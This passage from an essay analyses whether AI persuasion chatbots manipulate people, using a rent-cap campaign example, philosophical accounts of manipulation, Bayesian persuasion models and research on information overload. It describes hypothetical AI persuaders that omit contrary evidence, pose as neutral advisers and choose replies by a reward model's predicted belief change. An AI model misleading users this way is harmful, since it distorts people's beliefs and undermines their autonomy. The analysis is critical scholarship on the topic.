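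On the mistake account, then, the group manipulated the recipient if it intended the recipient to give the claims more weight than it thought they deserved. Noggle also counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulation, and it is probably easiest to accuse the group of manipulation over the missing figures on landlords who stopped building.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that works by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

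One of their examples is a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described how the company could allegedly detect when teenagers felt insecure or useless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. But if a company did time an advertisement for such a moment, the teenager would not know why it had appeared then. That seems clearly manipulative, and concealment seems to be a large part of the reason.

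Other manipulation is done openly. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) repeats a case of Gorin's in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes how pleasant it is to be drunk, and makes no secret of why. After a stressful event she relapses, and she loses the promotion. The rival never tries to hide anything, so the case doesn't fit Susser and colleagues' suspicion that most apparently open cases are failed attempts at concealment.

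Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, a car salesman who plays on customers' pride manipulates only those who don't notice, although he says the same thing to all of them. The view would also imply that people who could have noticed are partly to blame. Klenk worries that governments would then educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators.

On the hidden-influence view, the obvious remedy for chatbots is to tell users that the AI has instructions to argue for one side. A similar warning made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiments, so this notice might stop the influence from counting as manipulation while hardly changing its effect on people's opinions. Defenders of the view can accept this and say that people who knew the chatbot's purpose and changed their minds anyway made their own decision.

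In the rent conversation the claims are in plain sight, but other things are not. The recipient sees neither the prompt nor the figures that the chatbot left out. An older version of the view makes more of such omissions. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets out four conditions that the political theorist Alan Ware proposed in 1981 for saying that A manipulated B:

- A changes B's tastes or values, the goods B chooses, B's reasons for choosing them, or the weight those reasons carry;
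- A restricts or structures B's alternatives, for example by withholding information, so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes;
- B doesn't know or doesn't understand how A is affecting the choice;
- people would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results.

The campaign group could well meet all four of Ware's conditions, none of which concerns exploiting a weakness. It changes how much weight the recipient gives evictions, its chatbot withholds the landlord figures, the recipient doesn't know this, and people would hold the group responsible.

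Susser and colleagues require that manipulation exploit a weakness, mainly the kind that a company finds by collecting personal data. Personal data hardly helped the chatbots in the 2025 experiments, so this main worry barely applies here. The chatbots could still exploit weaknesses that almost everyone shares, such as having no time to check 37 claims. Susser and colleagues also regard purely informational nudges, such as nutrition labels, as harmless because they encourage people to slow down and reflect, which a new claim every 23 seconds hardly does.

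On this account, the rent conversation is not manipulation if the recipient knows that the chatbot works for a campaign, but it probably is if the chatbot passes for a neutral adviser and the group is counting on nobody checking.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A persuader acts manipulatively towards someone if and only if:

1. the persuader aims to get them to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
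2. the persuader disregards whether the method reveals to them any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk later preferred the word "indifference" to "carelessness", because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan very carefully (*Rethinking Manipulation*). *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022) compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false.

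The best case for Klenk's account is a politician who notices that voters care about the environment and gives them good arguments for protecting it. She wins, though she has never cared about the environment herself. Noggle's account requires a mistake, which is hard to find here because the voters believed good arguments for a true conclusion. On Klenk's account she still manipulates them, because she would have used bad arguments just as readily. His account also covers the colleague who openly encourages a relapse.

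But Klenk's account also covers many other cases. The interview candidate in the suit isn't trying to reveal reasons to anyone, and neither is a parent who hurries a toddler into a coat by turning it into a race, or a friend who offers a hug because hugs work. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and thinks this is often permissible, because on this account "manipulation" is not a term of condemnation. That is consistent, but it means that calling something manipulation is a weaker criticism from Klenk than from Noggle, who set out in 1996 to show why every form of manipulation is blameworthy.

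On Klenk's account, whether the rent conversation was manipulative depends almost entirely on why the persuader chose the replies, not on their text. The group acted manipulatively if it asked for facts because they score highest in experiments, but not if it did so because it wanted people to understand the case for the cap.

The easiest case to judge is a system that uses a reward model to pick each reply by its predicted effect on belief. Suppose it has two true drafts, one that explains how the town collected its eviction figures and another that repeats three striking figures without explanation. If the reward model predicts that the second will shift belief slightly more, the system sends that one. It would also have sent a draft that gave no reasons if that draft had scored higher, which is very close to Klenk's description of how a manipulator chooses.

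One could reasonably object that a good teacher also tries several explanations and keeps whichever works, and nobody minds. But the teacher wants the explanation that best helps students see why something is so, and would drop one that made them agree without understanding. A campaign could come closer to what the teacher does by first throwing out drafts that mislead or wander off the point, and using the reward model only on the rest. It would then no longer disregard reasons altogether, but it would still choose among the remaining drafts by how much agreement they produce.

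### Whose intention?

So far the campaign group has been treated as the manipulator, but it wrote none of the text that the recipient read. Most accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something. Marcia Baron illustrates why with the example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says they never meant to and didn't realise they were doing it. The apology sounds strange, and Baron thinks this is because manipulation isn't the kind of thing people do by accident.

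Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two requirements about manipulators' intentions. The general requirement is only that manipulators must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that they must intend something in particular, such as getting the target to violate a norm of belief. Not everyone fully accepts even the weaker, general requirement. Kate Manne has argued that people can manipulate others unwittingly. For example, a relative might reliably get their way by sighing, yet be sincerely hurt if accused of manipulation.

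The model wrote the claims and left out the landlords, but whether language models have intentions is disputed. If they do not, the general requirement rules them out as manipulators, and the model is a tool that makes someone else's manipulation more effective. Even if models can have goals, this one would have argued against the cap if prompted to, so any aim it had in the rent conversation came from the campaign group.

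The developer is less plausibly the manipulator if it trained a general-purpose model and knew nothing about the rent cap. Even if it foresaw that campaigns would use the model, that doesn't mean it intended them to. But a developer that trains a model specifically to shift beliefs does intend to change people's minds, even if its customers choose the topic and direction. It also decides what the system will optimise.

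The remaining party is the campaign group that deployed the chatbot. It plainly intended the recipient to support the cap, which meets the general requirement, but it is much harder to show that it meets Noggle's specific requirement. When a human canvasser argues for a cap, the same person has the aim, chooses the facts, knows what is being left out and has some idea of how much weight each fact deserves. The campaign group wrote a line of instructions and may never have read the 37 claims. In that case, it doesn't know that they include eviction figures and has no view on whether the recipient will give those figures too much weight. The model chose the claims but may have no intentions. A conversation could therefore contain everything that would make a canvasser a manipulator on Noggle's account, without any one party meeting the definition.

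Carelessness fits this division of labour better. A group that runs thousands of conversations without reading any of them, and judges the results by how many people were persuaded, is disregarding whether its method reveals reasons. It can be careless without knowing what the claims were. Buying a ready-made persuasion system without asking how it picks its replies looks like more of the same disregard. The developer that chose predicted belief change as the system's only target could be careless too. So the account allows for more than one manipulator, and probably should.

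### Manipulation without a manipulator

Some philosophers would drop the intention requirement. Klenk (2022) focuses on the person being influenced and argues that, for their behaviour to be manipulated, an injustice has to explain it in the relevant way. Klenk asks readers to imagine *Othello* with a cyborg as Iago. What is wrong with Othello's belief about Desdemona seems to be the same in both versions, so the manipulator's inner life can't be what matters.

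This seems right about Othello, but the definition looks too broad. Suppose an employer illegally refuses to hire a woman because of her sex, and she takes a worse job elsewhere. An injustice explains what she did, but nobody manipulated her into it. Klenk could answer that the injustice doesn't explain her choice in the relevant way, but the definition would then need to specify what that way is. The account also can't settle on its own whether the rent conversation was manipulative. We would first have to know whether the recipient suffered an injustice, such as not hearing about the landlords, and that is much of what people disagree about.

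Another suggestion is to replace intention with something machines can clearly have. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, one of Klenk's posts at Cardiff University, proposes looking at non-accidental influence, which can include recommender systems and generative AI. This excludes sunny weather that puts voters in a good mood, but includes a system that sends a reply because of the effect the reply will have on belief. Classifying the system this way doesn't require deciding whether it wants anything.

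An account of manipulation that doesn't require intention may cover too much. A baby's cry affects parents non-accidentally, since evolution presumably favoured cries that get attention, but we don't normally call crying manipulation. Companies also train ordinary chatbots partly on what users prefer, so nearly everything those chatbots write is shaped partly by its effect on people. The account needs a further condition to separate these cases from the persuasive reward model. Klenk's criterion of indifference to reasons could supply one if we apply it to the selection process instead of to a mind. We would then ask whether the process favours replies that reveal reasons or only replies that move people. Companies could answer this by publishing what they trained a system to maximise. The answer would still be a matter of degree, because training for user approval rewards both helpful reasons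 and merely pleasing language.

A broad definition of manipulation may also be more acceptable for machines than for people. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans. If so, a definition that is far too harsh on babies and nervous interview candidates might still make a sensible rule for chatbots. But under that definition, finding that someone was manipulated would no longer establish who is to blame. The recipient in the rent conversation could have a real complaint even if the group, the developer and the model each had a fair excuse.

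### How the verdicts compare

In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his 2025 book on manipulation, Shlomo Cohen reviews the existing accounts and suspects that manipulation can't be defined. He instead treats it as a cluster of features that come in degrees, including exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. On this approach, the rent conversation is somewhat manipulative. It becomes more so if the recipient thinks they are talking to a neutral adviser, and less so if the chatbot mentions the landlords.

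The verdicts below are for the conversation as first described, without a reward model unless the table mentions one.

| Account | What the verdict depends on | Did the group manipulate the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Whether the claims stopped the recipient's reasoning from working properly | No, unless framing or overload did this |
| Failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Whether the group used the claims because they support the cap or only because they work | No if it believes in its case; yes if any effective argument would have done |
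| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Whether the group meant people to overweight the claims or miss relevant facts | Yes if it did; hard to establish if it never read the claims |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Whether the recipient could easily tell what was influencing them, and whether it exploited a weakness | No if the chatbot's role was clear; probably yes if it posed as neutral and relied on nobody checking |
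| Carelessness (Klenk) | Why the group chose a fact-heavy method | Yes if only for its effect; a reward model that scores nothing but belief change makes this the likely verdict |

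## True but selected evidence

Premise 2 of the standard argument is that accurate, relevant facts are reasons a person can inspect and reject. The main difficulty for this premise is omission, because true claims from one side can make a bad policy look almost certain to work. The chatbot in the rent conversation, for example, left out the landlords who stopped building.

### How true facts can mislead

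Suppose researchers have produced 94 findings about rent caps, of which 37 favour the cap and 57 count against it. The findings are independent of each other and equally strong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the effect of each one:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the cap would help tenants than if it would not. In this example, it is 1.2 for each favourable finding and 1/1.2 for each unfavourable one, so no single finding changes the odds much. The recipient starts at even odds (50%) that the cap would help tenants.

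A recipient who hears only the 37 favourable findings, and treats them as a fair sample of the evidence, ends with odds of 1.2³⁷ to 1, which is about 850 to 1, or 99.9%. Someone who hears all 94 ends with odds of 1.2³⁷⁻⁵⁷ to 1, which is about 1 to 38, or 2.5%. A landlords' association could take a third person down to 0.003% by presenting only the other 57, and every claim in all three conversations would pass a fact-check.

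Real findings overlap, which makes the numbers less extreme. If the 37 counted as only ten independent findings and the 57 as only fifteen, the listener would end at 86% after the one-sided conversation and 29% after the complete one. Real listeners also move much less, by around 13 points on an attitude scale, presumably because they give each claim less weight or suspect that there is another side. But the example shows that selection can reverse a conclusion even when the listener handles each fact correctly.

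High information density makes selective evidence more misleading, because long lists suggest completeness. A defender of premise 2 can correctly reply that the chatbot never said its list was complete, but someone who hears 37 facts in favour of a cap could still easily think they have heard most of what matters. After hearing only three, they would know there must be more to say.

It also makes selection hard to catch, because accuracy checks usually score claims one at a time. Some recent work on AI tries to account for selection. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists selective citation of real sources among the kinds of deception by language models. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies AI models that judge claims against evidence and can give a separate verdict to claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. According to its title, the models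 under-use verdicts of this kind. *JANUS* (2026) tests how much having a goal distorts what models write from a set of facts. It draws on older research in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers changed how important people thought those arguments and numbers were. So a persuader can mislead by arranging true facts as well as by choosing them.

The most direct check is to compare the evidence a persuader used with the evidence it could have used. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) does part of this for arguments about a criminal charge. An AI auditor receives a numbered list of the real evidence in the case and records which items the persuader relied on, so the unused items are easy to identify. It separately records any facts the persuader invented. No such list exists for rent caps, so an auditor would first have to compile one,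 and the two sides would probably disagree about what belonged on it.

### Breakey's account of rational manipulation

The philosopher Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that a person can manipulate someone while giving only sound arguments. In his example, Anna is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion from them, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

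1. **Persuasive aim:** the persuader aims to convince the other person of a thesis.
2. **Sincere thesis:** the persuader believes the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. **Misleading evidence:** the persuader knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. **Deliberate suppression:** the persuader chooses not to mention this information, out of concern that it could mislead the other person into rejecting the thesis.
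5. **Innocent expectations:** the other person has no compelling reason to expect the persuader to leave such information out.

Breakey has three objections to this behaviour, each based on a kind of autonomy. The first concerns consent. Bob presumably wants to base his decision on everything he would consider relevant, and Anna can't tell him what she is doing without spoiling the effect.

His second objection concerns epistemic autonomy, a person's standing as someone who can weigh evidence. Anna has decided that Bob would reason badly about the facts she leaves out, so she does the reasoning for him without his knowledge. Bob's belief is also fragile because he has never heard the case against it. When he does, he may abandon the belief and stop trusting Anna. Anna also loses the chance to learn from Bob, who might have shown her that those facts matter more than she thought.

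The third is about personal autonomy, a person's right to run their own life even if others reason better. If Anna steers Bob's beliefs, the choices he bases on them are less his own. Breakey adds that many people value working things out for themselves, not just ending up with true beliefs.

Bob's consent seems to matter most here. If he had asked for the best case for Anna's side, he would be using his own judgement about how to learn, and she would not be treating him as a poor reasoner by giving it to him. Without his consent, all three objections apply.

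Breakey also considers the defence that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could look for the missing facts elsewhere. He replies that Bob doesn't know what he doesn't know, and that a liar isn't excused just because the victim could have checked. He also denies that the value of true beliefs justifies the practice, except perhaps in rare emergencies, because Anna may be wrong about abortion and people who feel entitled to manage what others know tend to overestimate their own judgement.

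### Applying the conditions to a chatbot

The rent conversation meets the first condition, because the campaign group wants to change the recipient's mind. The sincerity condition is harder to apply. A model that would argue against the cap after a small change to its prompt doesn't sincerely hold the thesis in any ordinary sense. The group may hold it sincerely, but may never have seen the landlord figures, which the model could have supplied. As with Noggle's account, the group and the model could each meet part of the definition without either meeting all of it.

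This doesn't excuse anyone, since Breakey says explicitly that an argument may avoid one of his conditions and still be wrong, perhaps for the same reasons. Anna's sincerity is the most sympathetic thing about her, because she is trying to lead Bob to what she believes is true. A persuader that would lead him to either conclusion has no such defence, and all three objections still apply to how it treats him. A persuader who knew all 94 findings and reasoned well would give the cap a 2.5% chance of helping, and so couldn't meet the sincerity condition. Someone who presented the 37 anyway would be arguing for a conclusion they had good reason to think false.

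Suppression is also easier to establish for a chatbot than for most human speakers. Breakey allows a persuader to give the strongest points prominence, and to concentrate on them when time is short. But he says this excuse no longer applies once a long or repeated discussion has given the persuader the chance to mention the contrary evidence. A chatbot that has made 37 claims has had that chance. Dropping one claim to mention the landlords would barely weaken the campaign's case, since the last dozen claims probably add little persuasion. Someone writing for a general audience can also say that no article could address every reader's concerns, but a chatbot can't use that excuse because it is answering one person.

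The recipient's expectations matter most. Breakey describes four things that can give people fair warning of selection:

- an explicit statement, as when a court tells jurors that rules of evidence keep some information from them;
- a recognised role, such as politician or salesperson;
- openly adversarial behaviour, as in a quarrel;
- known expertise, which is why nobody expects a science teacher to present the case for a conspiracy theory.

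If the chatbot starts by saying that it works for a tenants' campaign and will argue for the cap, the recipient has fair warning, and the conversation isn't rational manipulation. If it appears as a general assistant that happens to favour the cap, the usual signs of advocacy are all missing. Breakey also discusses a buyer whose best friend sells cars. The buyer may expect the friend to put friendship before the job and mention a car's faults. Someone who uses one assistant for recipes, tax questions and medical worries may similarly expect it to be frank about rent caps, even if it carries a small "sponsored" label.

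A weakness of relying so heavily on expectations is that they can change for bad reasons. If people came to assume that every chatbot hid the other side, then on Breakey's account no chatbot could rationally manipulate them, but they would be no better informed. The account explains when a recipient has grounds to complain about unexpected selection, but it was not meant to measure how much selection damages people's beliefs. Economists have models that come closer to measuring this.

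### What silence reveals

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proves that if the buyer can detect any withholding, the salesman discloses everything relevant. He credits this result largely to an earlier paper by Sanford Grossman.

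Suppose a campaign group holds a study that scores a rent cap from 0 to 4, with each score equally likely, and everyone knows the group has the study. The group can publish the true score or say nothing.

1. If silence told people nothing, they would assume the average score, 2. A group with a 3 or a 4 does better by publishing.
2. Silence now means 0, 1 or 2, which average 1, so a group with a 2 publishes as well.
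3. Silence now means 0 or 1, which average 0.5, so a group with a 1 publishes.
4. Only a 0 is left, and everyone knows what silence means.

Under these conditions, a one-sided persuader can't mislead a rational listener, because the listener assumes the worst about anything missing. This is the best theoretical defence of selective advocacy, but it requires the listener to know what the speaker could have said. Milgrom recognises that this is an extreme assumption. It means that a buyer can, in effect, verify a seller's statement "I have reported everything I know."

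The result weakens when listeners are unsure what the speaker knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test of a product sometimes gives no clear result. A seller with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. Suppose that half of all products are good, that 80% of sellers know which kind they have, and that only those with good news speak. Then 60% of all sellers stay silent, and 10% of all sellers have a good product without knowing it, so a silent seller's product has a one in six chance of being good. If only 20% of sellers know, the chance rises to 44%, and silence hardly counts against the product.

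Milgrom also considers a salesman who has *N* facts and a buyer who can absorb only *k* of them. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing strategy), the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts. The buyer expects this and assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one.

This is close to the position of a recipient who knows that the chatbot is choosing 37 findings out of 94. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, each finding has a 6 in 11 chance of favouring the cap if the cap would help, and a 5 in 11 chance if it would not. The probability that at least 37 of 94 findings are favourable is then about 99.9% if the cap would help and about 90% if it would not. Hearing 37 favourable findings should therefore multiply the odds by only 0.999/0.90, or about 1.11. The same true claims support very different conclusions, depending on how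 the listener thinks the chatbot chose them:

| What the listener believes | Probability that the cap would help |
|---|---|
| The 37 findings are a fair sample of the evidence | 99.9% |
| The chatbot chose them from 94 and had room for only 37 | 53% |
| The chatbot chose them from 94 and had room for every favourable one | 2.5% |

In the last row, the listener works out that the other 57 findings must be unfavourable. Few listeners could do this, because they don't know how many findings exist. The problem is worse with a language model, which has an enormous store of facts to select from. If the chatbot were choosing from 200 such findings, at least 37 would almost certainly be favourable whether or not the cap worked, so the list would be worthless as evidence about the cap.

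Even in much simpler settings, people don't seem to allow enough for what others leave out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which some participants held private information and could disclose it to others. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Recipients of AI persuasion rarely get any feedback, and the missing information could be almost anything.

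### The prosecutor and the judge

Even a listener who understands the persuader perfectly can't always avoid being influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

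Without evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. But the prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants:

- all 30 guilty defendants get a result that points to guilt;
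- so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones;
- the other 40 innocent defendants get a result that clears them.

When the result points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50%. The judge is then indifferent between the verdicts, and by assumption she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor hasn't lied or hidden anything, and the judge has made no mistake.

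The judge gains nothing from this evidence. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. Influence can be truthful, transparent and fully rational for the recipient, and still benefit only the persuader.

The prosecutor influences which facts will be available to report, whereas Milgrom's salesman only chooses among facts he already knows. Like the prosecutor, a campaign group could pay for a study of evictions in the cap's first year, when benefits might appear, and not for one of housebuilding over ten years. A rule against hiding known evidence would not prevent this kind of selection, because the group could publish the whole study.

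The prosecutor can change the judge's belief in individual cases, but not her average belief across all defendants. That average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%, which is the 30% she started with. This suggests a rough test of whether people allow for selection. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, chatbots moved people towards the assigned side on average, across hundreds of issues. If people had started with well-calibrated views and discounted properly for selection, movements towards and away from that side should have roughly cancelled out. Perhaps they didn't discount enough. The test is rough because an attitude rating isn't a probability, and people who had never heard the case for a policy may have started out underrating it.

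*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework to AI. In its experiments, one language model tried to change another's stance on a seven-point scale. The most persuasive model, DeepSeek-R1, shifted the other model's stance by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Training a small Llama model to persuade raised its three-round average from 0.21 to 0.38 points, so training can improve this kind of persuasion. The models relied most often on evidence, credibility and claims about impact. Human participants only judged whether the changes in stance were reasonable, so the study provides little evidence of how much people would change their own.

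### Whether advocacy is an excuse

The campaign group can fairly say that all advocates select their evidence. Barristers don't argue the other side's case, and election leaflets don't list the best reasons to vote for someone else. If one-sidedness alone were manipulation, most of democratic politics would be manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, gives the selective use of facts as its example of a case where there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

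But the examples people use to defend advocacy come with protections. A barrister speaks in front of an opponent, to people who know a barrister's job. Prosecutors have further duties. In *Brady v. Maryland*, which Kamenica and Gentzkow cite, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. A leaflet has fewer protections, but voters can recognise it as campaign material and usually get leaflets from the other side. The private conversation with the rent chatbot has none of these protections unless someone adds them.

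A chatbot has an advantage over a leaflet because the recipient can ask it for the best argument against the cap. If it answers honestly, the earlier omission matters much less. If it changes the subject, lack of space can't explain the evasion. But recipients have to think of the question, and someone who has just read 37 good reasons may not see the need to ask.

Advocates can be excused for selecting evidence when the recipient knows they are doing it and has a realistic way to hear the other side. The campaign group would have a good defence if its chatbot announced its role and answered questions about landlords frankly, but a poor one if the chatbot merely argued one side as a barrister does, with no opposing barrister to present the other.

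### Possible remedies

Disclosing the persuasive aim is easy and addresses much of Breakey's complaint, since the recipient can then decide whether to listen. It does less to make people's beliefs accurate. A similar notice made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiments. Even a recipient who discounted the evidence perfectly would end at about 53% in the 94-finding example. That is much better than 99.9%, but the recipient would have learned almost nothing from the conversation and would still be far from the 2.5% that all the evidence supports.

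A duty to state the strongest contrary fact would give the recipient something to investigate, but on its own it would barely change their confidence. If the chatbot added one of the 57 unfavourable findings to its 37 favourable ones, a recipient who took the list at face value would still be 99.9% confident that the cap would work. A contrary fact that was ten times more probable if the cap failed than if it worked would lower this only to about 99%. The persuader might also choose a weak fact and call it the strongest, and one concession could make the rest of the list look fairer than it is.

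Telling the recipient about the balance of evidence would help much more. One sentence disclosing that 57 comparable findings point the other way would be enough to take the recipient from 99.9% to 2.5%. Real evidence is harder to count because studies differ in quality and often overlap. But a chatbot could at least say whether most of the research it knows of supports its side, and an auditor could check that statement more easily than the selection of 37 separate claims.

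An opposing advocate would present evidence that the first one has no reason to mention. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between persuaders isn't generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but that it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some persuader wants it known. A tenants' campaign and a landlords' association come close to meeting this condition, because each wants people to hear what the other leaves out.

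*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence takes money or effort, adding a persuader can leave the listener worse off, because each persuader may reveal less when others are revealing information. This should be a smaller problem for chatbots, which can produce another claim with very little of either.

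Equal time can also mislead the recipient when the evidence is lopsided. If each side has room for 37 findings, the recipient hears 37 for the cap and 37 against, and still thinks it has a 50% chance of helping, although the full evidence puts that chance at only 2.5%. Equal time still prevents the worst errors, and an opponent could use some of its time to say that it has 20 findings left over. An accurate statement of the balance of evidence would correct the recipient's beliefs far more than equal time does, but it depends on the persuader's honesty. An opposing advocate works even if the persuader is dishonest, but someone has to pay for one and put it in the same conversation, and the recipient then has 74 claims to weigh instead of 37.

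## When there are more facts than a person can weigh

The volume of evidence may be a problem even when the evidence needs no correcting. Suppose that nearly all the good evidence favours the rent cap, and that the chatbot represents it fairly, making 37 true claims in 14 minutes. Could the number of reasons alone fail to respect the recipient's rational agency?

### Eleven seconds per claim

Six replies of 294 words come to 1,764 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates from 190 studies with 18,573 participants that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, the six replies take about 7.4 minutes to read. The remaining 6.6 minutes allow about 11 seconds for each of the 37 claims, assuming the recipient types nothing.

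If this recipient sends six 20-word messages, typing them at 40 words per minute takes three minutes. The table shows how much time that leaves at the average reading speed and at both ends of the range that covers most adults.

| Reading speed (words per minute) | Minutes spent reading | Seconds left per claim without typing | Seconds left per claim with three minutes of typing |
|---|---|---|---|
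| 175 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 238 | 7.4 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 8.3 |

People also think while they read, and reading takes about another 12 seconds per claim at the average speed. That is probably long enough to understand a figure about evictions and wonder whether the town it comes from is similar, but it isn't long enough to look the figure up.

Comparing the claims with each other is harder. The share of income that tenants spend on rent and the number of households that moved out may be separate reasons for a cap, or two signs of the same housing shortage. Five claims form 10 pairs, 12 claims form 66, and 37 claims form 666. Most of these pairs need no thought, but the recipient has to work out which ones do. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, describe a similar idea from psychology, cognitive load theory. According to the theory, the strain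 on working memory depends on how many pieces of information a person must consider together and how much they depend on each other, so two texts of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Recipients could have taken longer than the 14 minutes. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the software ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. Someone who spent four minutes on each of six replies would have had 24 minutes, or about 27 seconds per claim after reading. So the shortage of time was partly the recipients' own choice, although they were paid participants with little reason to take longer.

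### When more information makes decisions worse

In *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, Eppler and Mengis (2003) reviewed 97 articles on information overload and found several competing definitions. Some compare the time needed to process the information with the time a person has, which matters most for the rent conversation. Others go by whether people feel stressed or confused, so a person can be overloaded by one definition but not another.

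The best-known finding in this research is that people make better decisions as they get more information, up to a point, and then make worse ones. When they have too much information, they find it harder to set priorities and to recall what they read earlier. Eppler and Mengis consider this inverted-U pattern confirmed, though they note that some researchers dispute it.

A newer review, *Information overload research in accounting* (Hartmann and Weißenberger, 2023), supports a weaker conclusion. It covers mostly experiments in which people judged companies from financial figures, often to predict bankruptcy. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy tends to fall once the amount of information passes some threshold, but the individual results are mixed. Five of the experiments added only relevant information, which makes them the closest match to the rent conversation. In one of these,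 accuracy rose and then fell as information was added. Another found a decline, and the other three found no significant effect.

The evidence on how people use information is more consistent. In five studies, people who got more information used a smaller share of it. This can be harmless, since someone who uses ten of 37 claims still uses more than someone who gets five and uses them all. But in a 1990 experiment by Chewning and Harrell, some participants used fewer items when the number available rose from six to eight, without realizing it.

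People also seem to be poor at noticing overload. Most of the studies that measured confidence found that extra information didn't change it. In one experiment, people felt more overloaded when they went from too little information to the right amount, but not significantly more when they went from the right amount to too much. If this is typical, recipients can't rely on feeling overloaded as a sign to slow down.

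These experiments make it plausible that someone could finish the rent conversation feeling well informed after using only a small part of what the chatbot said. They don't show that 37 claims are too many for a conversation, because combining eight financial ratios into one prediction is an unusual task and a chatbot explains its claims as it goes.

### Longer answers from AI

Two experiments used text written by AI, although their longest texts were much shorter than the replies in the rent conversation. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning problems. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and in seven of them the researchers replaced the correct conclusion with a wrong one. They estimate that people caught the error 25% of the time in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

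The upside-down U predicts that pattern, but the study is too small to establish it. The seven flawed answers were spread over three lengths, an average of just over two per length, so one unusually obvious error could have produced the peak. The uncertainty intervals for medium and long answers also overlap.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) provides stronger evidence that length can affect people's confidence without improving their judgement. In the part of the research that varied length, 179 people estimated how likely an AI's answers to factual questions were to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement of how sure the AI was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

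The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. That probability was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues took length as a sign of correctness when it wasn't one, and the argument that volume can be disrespectful depends on people making this kind of mistake. A defender of long replies could point out that the questions were hard and that most participants lacked the knowledge to judge an explanation of any length. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and the researchers varied the number of words, not the number of claims.

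### The Gish gallop

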